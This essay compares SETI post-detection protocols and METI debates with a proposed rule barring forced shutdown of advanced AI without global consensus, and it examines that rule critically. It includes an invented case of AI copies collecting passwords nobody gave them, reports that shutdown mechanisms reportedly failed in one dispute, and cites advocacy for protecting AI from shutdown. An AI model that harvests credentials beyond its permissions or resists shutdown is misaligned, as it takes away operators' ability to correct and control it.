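# First-contact rules for alien and machine intelligence, and who may shut a powerful AI system down

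## What a contact rule is, and what a ban on forced shutdown would say

First contact is the first confirmed encounter between humans and a non-human intelligence, meaning a mind or system that reasons and acts. The phrase comes from astronomy and science fiction, where the other party lives on another planet. Astronomers who work on SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, have written voluntary principles for what to do if a search succeeds. Under these post-detection rules, the discoverers check the signal, make it public, and send no reply until after international consultation. More generally, a contact rule governs what people may do between finding another intelligence and deciding together how to treat it.

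Contact rules often include an ethics panel, a standing group of scientists, ethicists, lawyers and others that advises on or decides how to treat the newcomer. The SETI Institute reports that the SETI committee of the International Academy of Astronautics, which drew up the astronomers' declaration, will set up a permanent group of this kind that can only advise. *We Need a Diplomatic Game Plan for When We Meet E.T* (Axe, 2023) describes a draft treaty that goes further. A United Nations committee would vet every message to the aliens, and the General Assembly would then have to approve it. A friendly alien probe would get the legal rights of a human ambassador.

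Some writers want similar rules for advanced AI. The most demanding version, here called the consensus-to-stop rule, holds that nobody may forcibly shut down such a system without the agreement of the world's states. Its appeal comes from the comparison with alien contact, so that comparison should be examined first.

### The comparison with an alien arrival

The comparison between alien and machine intelligence is more than fifty years old. *SETI, artificial intelligence, and existential projection* (Charbonneau, 2024) describes how scientists at the first US–Soviet conference on SETI in 1971, most of them astronomers, discussed how AI might revolutionise or destroy the world. Alien intelligence could also turn out to be machine intelligence. According to Smithsonian magazine's *SETI and the Rise of the Machines*, the astronomer Seth Shostak thinks intelligent extraterrestrials are more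 likely to be machines than living organisms.

The AI researchers Edmon Begoli and Amir Sadovnik turned the comparison into a research programme. Their essay is one of three in *3 Ways to Keep AI on Our Side* (Schneier, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), published in IEEE Spectrum. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as systems that can perform any intellectual task a human can. They complain that companies trying to build AGI study its safety and social effects only as far as their leaders see fit, and that universities lack the money for a serious effort. SETI offers a model because its researchers had to prepare with some rigour for something that might never happen.

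Begoli and Sadovnik's programme is to define AGI, detect it and then interact with it. SETI researchers first decided to look for narrowband radio signals that stand out from the cosmic background and that, as far as anyone knows, only intelligent life produces. AGI has no such signature, and researchers dispute which skills count as intelligence, how general an AGI's abilities must be, and whether it must be conscious. When a candidate radio signal turns up, an expert group checks its type, looks for repetition and has several facilities confirm it. For machines, Begoli and Sadovnik propose a battery of tests covering creative problem-solving, rapid learning, reasoning and goal-directed behaviour, with IQ tests as a baseline for one dimension. They acknowledge that psychologists designed IQ tests for humans, so a machine may score very high on one and fail at much simpler tasks, or have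 abilities that no existing test measures.

On interaction, the essay mostly asks whether an AGI would be a new form of life, what rights it would have, and how people should contain it. It calls for internationally recognised AGI protocols modelled on SETI's, which stress validation, transparency and cooperation between countries. It does not propose a ban on shutdown, and it lists containment among the matters to prepare for, so nobody can fairly cite it in support of such a ban.

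They also admit two limits to the analogy. Humans would make AGI but have no control over whether extraterrestrials exist. Engineers will probably build AGI gradually, so detecting it might take years or decades, whereas alien contact could come suddenly.

Both limits weaken a shutdown rule more than they weaken the research programme. A contact rule needs a clear starting point, and the confirmation of a signal provides one. If AGI arrives gradually, there is no such point, and somebody has to choose a threshold and justify it. The human origin of AI matters even more. An alien civilisation has no operator, owner or off switch within human reach, so the astronomers never had to write a rule about turning one off. They restricted replies instead. The consensus-to-stop rule applies the idea of asking everyone first to shutdown, which has no counterpart in the alien case.

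The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the comparison for a different purpose, to explain why AI might be dangerous. In the opening essay of his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, he gives what he calls the "second species" argument, which starts from the premise that AGIs would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans, and concludes that this is scary. He adds that chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans. He concedes that this is "very far from airtight logic". Greater power in another species endangers humans only if its aims conflict with theirs, or if it cares too little to leave them room, and the premise includes nothing about aims. Carlsmith also points out that with AI "we get to build the aliens in question", so humans can try to shape its aims, whereas they would have to take the aims of real aliens as they found them.

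Carlsmith is more interested in how much the picture of a threatening rival leaves out. He compares two documentaries. In one, a diver slowly wins the trust of an octopus. In the other, an activist spends thirteen summers among grizzly bears, refusing to carry bear spray, until a bear kills and eats him. Carlsmith thinks the activist misjudged the danger but was right that the bears were fellow creatures. He thinks AI systems could likewise be deadly and still have moral status, meaning that they matter for their own sake.

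So the alien comparison cannot decide the shutdown question. It gives anyone who takes it seriously reasons both to consult ethicists before destroying a new kind of mind and to stay able to shut that mind down. Carlsmith also weakens one of the limits that Begoli and Sadovnik concede, because he finds a very fast arrival of superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual work) "worryingly plausible". In that case AI could arrive almost as suddenly as a signal from space, with much less time to convene anybody.

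### What the rule would have to specify

The rule "No forced shutdown without global consensus" does not specify which systems it covers, which acts it forbids, whose agreement it requires, how much agreement is enough, or what happens to the system during deliberations.

In an invented example, a Canadian company has built a very capable AI system and runs copies of it in data centres in Canada, Ireland and Singapore. Irish hospitals use it to schedule operations, and the port of Singapore uses it to direct ships. The company's engineers discover that some copies have been collecting passwords that nobody gave them. The Canadian government orders the company to stop the system everywhere. The company objects, and the Irish and Singaporean governments are undecided.

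**Which systems.** Proposals for protecting AI tend to use either a test of capability or a test of experience. A capability test is hard to apply because AGI is hard to define and measure. An experience test, which covers systems that may feel something, is no easier to apply. *Legitimacy Before Capability*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, bases its moral concern on "signs of experience" in AI. *The Doctrine of Sovereign Sentience*, posted on the same forum, lists seven conditions for full recognition, including a memory that shapes later behaviour and a tendency toward self-preservation, but says that it is not a test or a benchmark. A system that plans very well but feels nothing would pass a capability test and fail an experience test. An experience test can also be abused. Carlsmith warns that developers will train AIs to seem human and that the AIs may have incentives to appear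 more sentient than they are.

The Canadian company would have to know the answer before the morning of the passwords, since nobody can settle the nature of consciousness during an emergency. It would also have to know what counts as one system. If every running copy does, halting a single misbehaving process in Singapore needs the consent of the world. Engineers already make finer distinctions. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a commercial product that lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account.

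Forced shutdown could mean a pause, a deletion or a hasty stop. A trained AI system is largely a very big file of numbers, called weights, that computers load and run. A pause stops the system but keeps its weights, stored memories and unfinished work, so it can start again. Deletion destroys every copy of the stored system, so nobody can run it again. A hasty stop keeps the weights but may lose whatever the system held in working memory. That loss could matter morally if moral status belongs to the running process rather than the file.

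Cutting off access is a further act, and it can mean two things. Some users can lose access to the system while it keeps running for others, or engineers can revoke the passwords and network connections through which the system acts on the world. The computers stay on in both cases. An order to shut down a system may not stop it. *Affective Preconditions for AI Safety*, a commentary on the February 2026 dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon, counts three shutdown mechanisms activated in nine days and says that none held.

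The effect of a ban on forced shutdown depends largely on whether "shutdown" includes a pause. If the rule forbids only deletion, the Canadian government can have every copy paused within hours and spend a year debating what to do next. If it forbids pauses too, it removes the only measure that lets operators either restart the system or delete it later.

A "forced" shutdown can mean stopping a system against its operator's will, as in the Canadian case, and a ban would then mainly restrain governments. It can also mean stopping a system against whatever the system itself can be said to want. A ban would then bind the operator too, even when it wanted to retire an old product.

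A ban on forced shutdown would have to say whose agreement a shutdown needs. The narrowest answer is the countries that host the computers, here Canada, Ireland and Singapore. The widest is all 193 member states of the United Nations. The other 190 would have neither the data centres nor the engineers, but one reason to ask them is that a system that steals passwords can do harm in countries where it has no hardware. Other candidates are the operator, an ethics panel, or the AI system itself.

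*Participatory Framework for a Global AGI Constitution*, by Smitsman, Goertzel and colleagues, comes closest to a worked-out answer. It proposes a Global Governance Council, chosen through a transparent democratic process, that could intervene when AGI presents a clear and imminent threat to public safety or critical infrastructure. A separate Global Ethics Council would advise it. States as such would have no vote on the shutdown, so the council's agreement would not amount to worldwide agreement.

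The effect of requiring "global consensus" for a shutdown depends on how many states must agree. Under unanimity, any one of 193 states could keep the system running, so Singapore could block the shutdown of machines in Canada. A two-thirds majority of all members would take 129 votes, and a simple majority 97. In United Nations practice, "consensus" usually means that no state formally objects, which is easier to reach than a unanimous vote but still lets any state block the decision. In its weakest sense, consensus could mean only consultation. Canada would then inform the other states, listen to their views and do as it planned.

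Smitsman and colleagues would use multi-signature authorisation, a cryptographic system that allows an action only after several key-holders approve it. They don't specify how many signatures it would need. A committee that needed five of nine could act quickly, but requiring all nine would bring back the veto.

A low threshold does not guarantee that a shutdown order will work, either. Axios says of powerful systems spread over many computers, "There's no single plug to pull." Canada can enforce its order on Canadian soil, but the copies in Ireland and Singapore will stop only if the company complies or those governments help.

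**What happens during consultation.** This blank is the easiest to overlook and may matter most. Under the astronomers' rule, people send nothing while they consult. If the consensus-to-stop rule specifies no default, the system keeps running. In the example, the copies would go on collecting passwords throughout the debate and might spread to a data centre in a fourth country, whose government would then want a say in the decision.

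The drafters could instead make a pause the default. Irish hospitals would have to schedule operations by hand and ships would queue outside Singapore. These are real harms, but people can recover from them. The rule would then ban only deleting the system without agreement, and the operator could keep an off switch. As a compromise, engineers could leave the system running for the hospitals and the port while cutting its other connections, provided they could be sure they had found them all.

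Slow consultation does not suit every case, even with aliens. The astronomer Avi Loeb, in *Protocol for Contact with Extraterrestrial Equipment*, argues that finding equipment sent by another civilisation would call for a new protocol of immediate engagement. Delay might make matters worse with a nearby object or a running AI system, but it won't with a radio signal from many light years away.

### Where the rule stands

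The consensus-to-stop rule appears in informal proposals, which usually include only parts of it. *Sign the Universal Declaration Sentient A.I. Rights*, a petition on Change.org, would protect AI from "unauthorized shutdown" but doesn't specify who could authorise one. *Legitimacy Before Capability* says that shutting down an AI with signs of experience should require "ethical justification and institutional oversight", but names no institution or threshold. Prasad, in *Covert Agreements and the Coming Sovereignty Shift*, discusses AI and non-human intelligence together and argues that institutions may control an AI system without having unlimited moral standing over any mind that emerges in it. This literature is some distance from official policy. Prasad's essay, for example, treats secret agreements between human institutions and non-human intelligences as one of two live possibilities.

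Several of these texts would not support the full rule. *The Doctrine of Sovereign Sentience* calls the deletion of certain minds "moral execution", but also says that if there is even a remote chance that a system is a misaligned AGI (one whose aims conflict with human interests), people must destroy it "without hesitation", which leaves no time for a vote. Smitsman and colleagues allow emergency intervention as a last resort, when AGI behaviour causes severe harm, and they list as an open question how to keep the oversight body from enabling abuse of power.

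Web searches for the rule's wording found no government, treaty or established institution that has adopted it, but they did not cover recent news and could have missed a very new adoption. The Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* opposes this approach, stating that powerful AI systems must have mechanisms that let human operators shut them down promptly, and that nobody should design systems able to resist shutdown. It would also prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, along with strong public support. The consensus-to-stop rule would instead require agreement for a shutdown, letting a powerful system run until the world agrees to stop it.

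## The view that nobody should answer an alien signal alone

The astronomers' rule against unilateral replies is the only contact rule with a long institutional history. The International Academy of Astronautics, a non-governmental body of space specialists, adopted it in 1989 and has revised it twice. Its supporters reason that anyone who answered an alien signal would be speaking for everyone on Earth, and that the answer might affect everyone, so no scientist, company or government should reply on its own authority. Nobody has yet had to apply the rule to a real detection. Its wording has changed on whether the rest of the world must agree to a reply or need only have a chance to discuss it.

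### From consultation to consent and back

Under the 1989 declaration, scientists who found a possible signal were to verify it, share the details with other researchers so that they could confirm it, and only then announce it, promptly and openly (summarised in Wright, Haramia and Swiney, 2022, *Geopolitical Implications of a Successful SETI Program*). The declaration's Principle 8 ruled out any response "until appropriate international consultations have taken place".

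Who would hold these consultations, and how, remained undecided. In 1995 the academy's SETI committee drafted a second declaration, on sending communications to extraterrestrials, but it stayed a draft. Garrett, Denning and colleagues (2025), in *SETI Post-Detection Protocols*, report that the academy presented both texts to the United Nations Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space in 2000. According to *Costs and Difficulties of Large-Scale 'Messaging', and the Need for International Debate* (2011), the UN committee received the 1989 principles without objection. It did not adopt them, and no state took on any obligation.

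*Post-Detection SETI Protocols & METI* (2016), by John Gertz, a former chairman of the SETI Institute's board, describes a stricter reply clause. It quotes signatories as promising not to respond without first seeking the "guidance and consent of a broadly representative international body", such as the United Nations. The 1989 text has no such phrase, so it seems to come from the shorter version that the academy adopted in 2010. Requiring consent matters as much here as it does for shutdown, since only a consent rule lets other countries stop a reply.

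The academy began its latest revision in 2022, and the drafters had the most trouble with the reply clause. According to Garrett and colleagues, the October 2024 draft was stricter than the 2010 text, and the August 2025 draft offered milder wording for discussion. By September 2025 the drafters had settled on the wording the academy later adopted. It requires consultation and drops the word "consent", but it explicitly rules out replying while the consultations last.

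Few people took part in this drafting. About 15% of the SETI committee's members commented in the spring of 2025. That August the drafters invited more than 350 people to respond, including early-career researchers and space lawyers, and received 30 replies. Of the 27 people who rated the draft as a whole, over 70% gave it at least 8 out of 10. In a press release, the International Academy of Astronautics (2026) said the update "involved more than 350" researchers and practitioners, which matches the number invited rather than the number who replied. The committee voted between December 2025 and January 2026. In *A new version of the SETI protocols*, Garrett, Denning and colleagues (2026) report a very high approval rate among those who voted. The academy's trustees then adopted the text.

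A small professional community wrote a rule about who may speak for humanity, and most people have never heard of it. In *Metalaw*, Bohlander sees a "democracy deficit" in how SETI researchers develop their protocols. *SETI and Democracy* (2020) raises the same concern and includes a public survey on who should decide about a reply.

### What the 2026 declaration asks for

The International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles*, dated 1 June 2026, has eight principles. It covers technosignatures, meaning any observable evidence of alien technology, such as a narrowband radio signal, laser light, the waste heat of a giant structure, or an artefact. It does not cover unexplained objects in the Earth's atmosphere.

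Discoverers should first try to confirm a candidate signal with several facilities, run by more than one organisation and using different instruments and methods. They need not disclose this work until they have confirmed the discovery, although they may have to speak up to stop rumours. News of a candidate can leak early. Garrett (2026) recalls in *Beyond the Beacon* that the candidate signal blc1 reached the press while astronomers were still analysing it. It turned out to be radio interference. If discoverers have reported a candidate that turns out to be a false alarm, they should promptly say so.

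A detection counts as confirmed when the other investigators involved agree and the discoverers judge the level of certainty credible; no outside authority certifies it. The discoverers or their institutions should then promptly give a full and open report to the public, the scientific community and the Secretary-General of the United Nations. A peer-reviewed report, with the data, the analysis and any message content, should also go to bodies including the International Astronomical Union and the UN's outer space committee. Copies of the data should be kept in at least two archives in different places, so that other scientists can check the result. If the evidence is a radio signal, the discoverers should seek international agreement to keep its frequencies clear.

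Principle 6 provides for the academy's permanent advisory group, the Post-Detection Sub-Committee, which should have international representation and include people from science, ethics, law, the social sciences and communications. Under Principle 8, researchers should also work with ethicists on standards for handling evidence, a phrase that was not in the September 2025 draft. In 2016 Gertz complained that the academy's standing SETI committee consisted mostly of astronomers and had no power to enforce anything. The new sub-committee addresses his complaint about membership, but it still cannot approve or forbid a reply.

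Under Principle 7, SETI researchers should cooperate with international consultations on whether to answer a signal and what to say. These consultations should take place through the United Nations and other broadly representative bodies, and "pending the outcome of such consultations, no reply should be sent."

### What the declaration leaves out

Nobody signs the declaration. Its drafters considered asking organisations to endorse it formally, but decided instead to treat its principles as the shared responsibility of the SETI community. The principles are meant for individuals and organisations that take part in the scientific search, and a defence ministry or a telecommunications company with a large dish may not count itself among them. Even among scientists, compliance depends on goodwill, though there is probably a good deal of it. Bohlander, a law professor and international judge,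 quotes no official commitment from any space agency, but a member of the European Space Agency told him in a private message that they thought the agency would probably follow the protocols. A senior US Army officer, also in a private message, told him that they knew of no American plan for first contact and that any such plan would most likely be classified.

The declaration also contains no procedure for the consultations, which it leaves to "a separate agreement, declaration, or arrangement". That agreement still does not exist, thirty-one years after the 1995 draft. The academy's press release presents a reply as a decision for all of humanity, but nobody has settled which states would take part, whether they would vote, or how anyone would know that the consultations had ended. A researcher who followed Principle 7 would stay silent for ever if they never ended. If they ended in deep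 disagreement, a government eager to transmit could claim that it had consulted and was free to act.

*Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (2026) describes the United Nations as the closest thing to a coordinating institution, but argues that the world lacks the political structure to decide on everyone's behalf whether to answer a signal. The international lawyer Richard Bilder, whose views Bohlander reports, found no binding law on the subject. Bilder would like a treaty but doubts that enough states would ratify one, since contact seems remote and only a few countries have the equipment to play a real part. He thinks a non-binding General Assembly resolution would be easier to obtain.

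The last gap is that the declaration does not cover messages that people send to the stars before detecting anything, which a footnote calls a "separate and distinct subject". Radio astronomers who have found no signal may therefore transmit without waiting for the United Nations, although they should wait before answering a signal.

### Messages that nobody asked for

People have already sent such messages. In 1974 astronomers used the Arecibo radio telescope to beam a short description of Earth and humanity at a star cluster thousands of light years away. Wright and colleagues think it was probably too brief for anyone to detect, and its senders meant it mainly to show that interstellar radio communication was possible. The Pioneer and Voyager spacecraft carry plaques and records for anyone who finds them. Many more radio messages have followed, mostly aimed at nearby stars. The practice,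 known as METI (messaging extraterrestrial intelligence), remains rare, privately funded and free of significant legal restriction.

Supporters of messaging point out that if every civilisation listens and none transmits, nobody will hear anything, so a species that only listens depends on others to transmit. They also argue that a deliberate message adds little danger because Earth is already visible, through the signs of life in its atmosphere and the radio waves its transmitters have leaked for a century. Some argue that the chance of harm is too uncertain to guide a decision either way, and others argue that the benefits outweigh a tiny risk.

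Gertz considers messaging aliens reckless. Humans have been able to signal across interstellar space for less than a century, so any civilisation they reach will almost certainly be far older and more capable, and nobody knows what it would want. If it were hostile, it might be able to destroy humanity from a distance. Gertz denies that ordinary radio leakage has already revealed humanity's presence. The leakage has had time to reach between 12,000 and 15,000 stars within 100 light years, but it is so weak that aliens would need gigantic receivers to detect it. Powerful astronomical radars are easier to detect, but he says their beams are narrow and seldom used, and he would restrict them too when a star lies behind the target.

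The claim that Earth is already visible is also hard to reconcile with the reasons for sending messages. A message is worth sending only if it makes contact more likely, and in that case it also raises whatever risk contact brings. Supporters could answer that aliens may know about life on Earth and still be waiting for an invitation. That is possible, but it would mean that sending a message could change what the aliens do.

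Both camps accept that nobody can measure the risk. Supporters of messaging think an unmeasurable danger does not justify a ban, while Gertz thinks nobody may gamble with the whole planet on a guess. He quotes Michaud, the retired American diplomat who drafted the 1989 declaration, as saying that deliberately calling attention to Earth "is not science, but policy". He also objects that one messaging group planned to seek approval only from its "peers", which he takes to mean a handful of radio astronomers. If each group decides for itself, the most optimistic one decides for everybody, a pattern philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

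Critics of the footnote also argue from consistency. *Costs and Difficulties of Large-Scale 'Messaging', and the Need for International Debate* observes that nobody seems to oppose consultation before a reply, and concludes that consultation matters even more before a first message, when people have no alien signal to study. This argument is weakened by the fact that a reply goes to a civilisation that certainly existed when it transmitted, whereas an unprompted message probably reaches nobody. But that makes harm less likely, not less serious, and it gives no reason to exempt unprompted messages from consultation altogether. The paper also points to a useful precedent in planetary protection. NASA restricts how missions bring samples back from other worlds because nobody can rule out a biological hazard, and it works with an international scientific committee on the rules.

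Gertz believes existing law forbids messaging aliens. He reads Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty as requiring international consultation before any experiment that could harm the Earth. But he admits that the treaty does not explicitly address activities on the ground, such as transmitting from a radio telescope, and that it has no enforcement mechanism. No government has applied the treaty this way. In 2016 he favored new laws with criminal penalties, along with a standing committee that would report to the UN Security Council.

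He also listed fallbacks in case the Security Council would not act. A coalition of countries with the right telescopes could run the committee. Failing that, a US government agency that ultimately reported to the president could run it. He even suggested a national law under which only the American president would receive the location and content of a signal. The American options would be quick to set up, but they would give one country a power that the reply rule was meant to deny to anyone acting alone.

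### A treaty for first contact

Gertz later proposed a more international plan. In *Interstellar Diplomacy*, Gertz (2023) warned that contact might be imminent and that nations had not planned for its aftermath. He drafted a 16-article treaty, the one that Axe describes, with its UN vetting committee and General Assembly vote. Every signatory could search for aliens but would have to tell the UN at once about any contact. If the aliens seemed hostile, the UN could shut off all communication from Earth.

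To make concealment harder, the treaty would let signatories inspect all of one another's SETI, space and astronomy programmes. Chinese and American scientists, for example, could look at each other's data. Universe Today's *Is Anyone Planning for Diplomacy with an Extraterrestrial Civilization?* quotes Gertz as wanting a committee with experts in fields from cryptology and epidemiology to game theory and religion. According to the article, he wants a treaty mainly because any one country could decide to signal by itself and so burden everyone else, including future generations.

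A General Assembly vote would fill the largest gap in the academy's declaration, which is that consultation may not produce a decision. It would also avoid the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members could veto a message. But Gertz expects first contact to come from a robotic probe inside the Solar System, perhaps one that has learned human languages and can converse almost in real time. Diplomats could hardly hold that conversation if a committee had to review each sentence and 193 states had to vote on it. The Assembly could approve a negotiating mandate in advance and let a small team work within it, but then the team would hold much of the real power.

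The astronomer Avi Loeb faces the same difficulty in *Protocol for Contact with Extraterrestrial Equipment*. He wants the United Nations to write the rules beforehand, so that a few researchers do not act on a whim. He thinks the safest first step is to observe the object with passive instruments and see how it responds to ordinary human activity. After that, people would have to decide in real time, because the right choice depends on how the object behaves.

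The experts whom Axe interviewed liked the idea of a treaty. The anthropologist and religion scholar John Traphagan said that all the world's countries should write it together, so that the United States and other Western powers did not control it. His colleague Ken Wisian, a geophysicist, doubted that states would ever agree to one. Gertz replied that climate agreements had taken decades too. His treaty would bind only the human side. In *Legal implications of an encounter with extraterrestrial intelligence*, Shakouri Hassanabadi similarly assumes that the human signatories of a pact with visiting aliens would have to respect the UN Charter and the Vienna Convention on the law of treaties.

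### Law for every intelligent species

In the 1950s the lawyer Andrew Haley proposed metalaw, a set of legal principles that would hold between humans and any other intelligent species. He thought the Golden Rule, to treat others as you would like them to treat you, was too human, because aliens may want quite different things. He replaced it with a rule to treat others as *they* would like to be treated.

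Ernst Fasan developed this into eleven rules, which Bohlander reproduces. Nobody may demand the impossible, and no species has to follow a rule that would amount to suicide. All intelligent species have equal rights in principle, including self-determination and living space. Each must avoid harming the others, repair any damage it does and keep its agreements, but may defend itself. One species' survival takes priority over another's development. Helping another species is an ethical principle but not a legal duty.

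Bohlander doubts that these rules would settle a real dispute. Suppose that humans fight a war alongside aliens who customarily enslave and eat those they defeat. Under Haley's rule, the humans should treat their allies as the allies wish, which means joining in. But the allies should treat the humans as the humans wish, which means excusing them. These obligations conflict, and metalaw has no court to choose between them. Two species that both want peace and distance could still follow the rule without trouble, but it fails when the wishes of two species conflict, which is when people most need law.

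Fasan's more specific rules do not solve the problem. Bohlander argues that the right of self-defence, combined with the priority of a species' own preservation, might justify exterminating another species. He also rejects the hope that an advanced civilisation would be ethical because it was rational. He points to the Nazis, who used the advanced science of their day for the Holocaust, and adds that a machine civilisation might have had little experience of other feeling beings from which to learn ethics. Because every contribution to metalaw has come from humans, nobody can know whether aliens would recognise any of it, though it can help humans prepare their opening position in a moral conversation with them.

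He concludes that we should stop guessing how aliens would behave and work out how humans should. That would include deciding whether human rights law could guide dealings with aliens, and whether the laws of war would forbid destroying a ship that carried an entire species if humanity otherwise faced enslavement or extinction. Bohlander also cites a 2020 paper by Kamil Muzyka on whether metalaw could govern relations between humans and artificial general intelligence. Bohlander's objection would apply there too, because a system that wanted to keep running and an operator who wanted to stop it would each have a claim under Haley's rule, and neither claim would override the other.

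### Whether states would try to keep contact for themselves

All these schemes assume that governments would share what they found. In 2020 Wisian and Traphagan argued that they might not. Centauri Dreams' *On SETI, International Law, and Realpolitik* (2020) quotes them on the "potentially enormous value" to a state of monopolising communication with aliens in order to dominate others technologically. Even a trivial piece of alien science might give one country a decisive advantage. They thought only around a dozen observatories could exchange signals with another star, so a government might try to seize or guard them, and its rivals might go to war to prevent it. Even a mistaken belief that a state was about to gain a monopoly could lead to war. Wisian and Traphagan recommended that SETI facilities adopt security like that of nuclear power plants and that researchers and their families receive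 protection.

Wright and colleagues reply that a monopoly would be very hard to obtain. Astronomers need large, versatile telescopes to search for an unknown signal, but once they know its direction and frequency, a much simpler dish is usually enough. Wright and colleagues estimate that such a receiver would cost between tens of thousands and millions of dollars, and engineers could adapt the enormous number of satellite dishes that already exist. Rivals would also have plenty of time to build their own equipment, because an answer from the nearest star would take at least eight years to arrive, and most stars that SETI researchers study are at least 200 light years away.

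Alien knowledge might not be useful either. Medieval scholars given a textbook on nuclear weapons could not have built a bomb, because they lacked the physics and the industry. If a country today were close enough to a breakthrough to use an alien hint, other countries would probably be close too. Wright and colleagues add that states seek prestige, and that a government that hid its discovery of alien life would give up the credit for perhaps the greatest scientific finding of modern times. Heavy security around observatories could convince rivals that there was something worth taking. Wright and colleagues recommend openness, better protocols and better-informed politicians.

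Their technical case is strong for a distant radio signal but weaker for a probe inside the Solar System, where conversation would be quick and whoever reached the probe first could keep it. Their paper says that light-travel delays would not help in that case. Their remedy for mistaken beliefs is also less reassuring than their physics. They admit that a leader could misjudge a signal's value and act on the mistake, and they rely on scientists to prevent this by explaining the facts clearly.

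Garrett, who chairs the academy's SETI committee and led the 2026 revision, has since shifted the argument from monopoly to competition. A signal may be a beacon, which shows only that somebody exists, or it may carry information that people could decode and use. Many parties could receive the same information without controlling the channel, and they would compete to decode it first. He thinks large companies would compete along with states, since some have the computing power, the AI systems and even the ground stations, and none has a duty to disclose what it finds.

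Such a race would reward haste. In the project A Sign in Space, artists and scientists transmitted a simulated alien message for the public to decode. Volunteers extracted the signal within days but took another year to find the diagram of amino acids inside it. Garrett warns that AI systems trained only on human material could produce a fluent translation that reflected their training more than the signal. A message might even contain software, in effect an AI system built by another civilisation, that people could run without understanding. Principle 7 would not stop them, because running a program is not sending a reply.

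Garrett still wants openness to be the default, since independent checking is the best protection against error and rumour. But openness makes the reply rule harder to keep, because once astronomers publish where a signal comes from, anyone with a suitable transmitter can answer it. Gertz would keep the coordinates secret until the world has decided, but concedes that this would be difficult in Western democracies, where many telescopes would have to help confirm the find. Garrett accepts that no protocol can force an unwilling state or company to be open. He expects that even a beacon with nothing to decode could prompt commercial or self-appointed senders to reply on humanity's behalf.

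## The view that a machine intelligence should be protected from shutdown

The astronomers' reply rule protects people on Earth from one another's hasty replies, whereas a rule against shutdown would protect the machine itself. The machine runs in a data centre that somebody owns, so defenders of such a rule have to explain why it should be protected at all. Some argue that people may be able to wrong an AI system. Others leave that question aside and argue that a capable system has good reason to strike first if it expects people to switch it off, so giving AI certain rights would make people safer.

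### Ending something that may matter for its own sake

The moral argument starts from the common view that killing is worse than most other harms because nobody can undo it. If an AI system has moral status, destroying it may be the same kind of wrong. A realistic chance that the system has moral status is enough for the argument, even without proof, because people can usually end a needless delay but can't reverse a wrongful deletion.

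Salib and Goldstein (2026), a law professor and a philosopher, summarise a dispute among philosophers about what moral status requires. Some think consciousness, the capacity for subjective experience, is enough. Others also require sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure or pain. On another view, a system fares well when it achieves its goals and badly when something frustrates them. This view would be the easiest to apply, because goals are easier to infer from behaviour than feelings are, but it might also cover many programs that nobody would hesitate to switch off.

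What makes a shutdown wrong depends on whether feelings or goals matter morally. If only feelings matter, a painless shutdown causes no suffering, and the harm must be the loss of good experiences the system would otherwise have had. A pause delays those experiences, while deletion prevents them permanently. If frustrated goals matter, even a pause does some harm because it interrupts the system's work. On either view, deletion is much worse than a pause, so the moral argument supports a ban on deletion far better than a ban on stopping the system.

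Tomlinson and Torrance, in *A Universal Declaration of AI Rights*, point out that an AI system can run in many copies at once and can move to new hardware when the old hardware fails. Human ideas about identity and death do not fit such a system, which further complicates the question of protection. Deleting one of a thousand identical copies may destroy nothing important. But if every running copy counts separately, anyone could create a million new claims to protection by copying a file.

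### What researchers say about present systems

The scientific evidence on machine consciousness is thin, and researchers interpret it through competing theories, several of which Salib and Goldstein list. One family of theories ties consciousness to the way information flows through a mind, which a computer might reproduce. Another ties it to quantum effects in biological brains, which would exclude today's computers. A third ties it to the relation between a body and the world, which counts against a system that only processes text. Some theorists think consciousness is an illusion in humans too. Depending on the theory, the same language model could be a serious candidate for consciousness or have no chance of it.

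Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues tried to work across this disagreement in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They used each of several leading theories to list the properties a conscious system should have, then checked AI systems against the lists. Their analysis suggested that no system of that time was conscious, but they saw no obvious technical barrier to building one with the listed properties. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued that there was a realistic possibility of conscious or strongly agent-like AI in the near future. They asked companies to acknowledge the issue, assess their systems and prepare policies, but did not claim that any existing system had moral status.

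A model's statements about itself are the most obvious evidence of whether it has feelings, and the easiest to misread. A language model learns from human writing, in which people often describe their feelings and their fear of death. Developers then train it in how to talk about itself. A model may therefore be repeating a pattern from its training whether it writes that it dreads being switched off or denies having any feelings.

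Some experiments test whether a model's reports about itself reflect its internal activity. In 2025 Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, inserted patterns representing particular concepts into the internal activity of the company's Claude models, then asked the models whether they noticed anything unusual. The best performer, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the inserted concept in about a fifth of the trials. So some of a model's reports about itself do depend on its internal activity, though unreliably. Lindsey did not take this as proof of consciousness, and a machine could presumably monitor its own states without feeling anything.

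This work justifies uncertainty about present systems, and the 2023 verdict concerns models that developers have since replaced. Salib and Goldstein think the uncertainty makes moral status a poor basis for law. They say that if lawmakers choose the wrong theory and deny protection to machines that can suffer, the result is a moral catastrophe. The opposite mistake is harmful too, since people would have to put up with a dangerous machine for the sake of feelings it did not have.

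They also doubt that people would be generous to machines. Most people accept that farm animals can suffer, yet factory farming is legal and common, and many consumers will pay only a little to prevent the suffering. Protection for machines, whose feelings are far more doubtful, would meet the same indifference.

The main objection to the moral argument, however, is that stopping a system can be justified even if its moral status is certain. Humans have full moral status, and the police may still stop a burglar by force. In the invented Canadian case, somebody would have to stop the copies that collect passwords even though they might be conscious. Their moral status would give the government a strong reason to pause them rather than delete them and to review the decision afterwards, but it would not give every other country a veto over the pause.

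### Keeping the model and switching it off

Anthropic has already adopted something close to a rule against deletion. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published in November 2025, it promised to keep the weights of every model it had publicly released, and of models it put to significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model about its development and use before retiring it from service, and to record any preferences the model expressed about future models. It did not promise to act on those preferences. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 gave broadly neutral answers about its own retirement and asked for more support for users attached to particular models.

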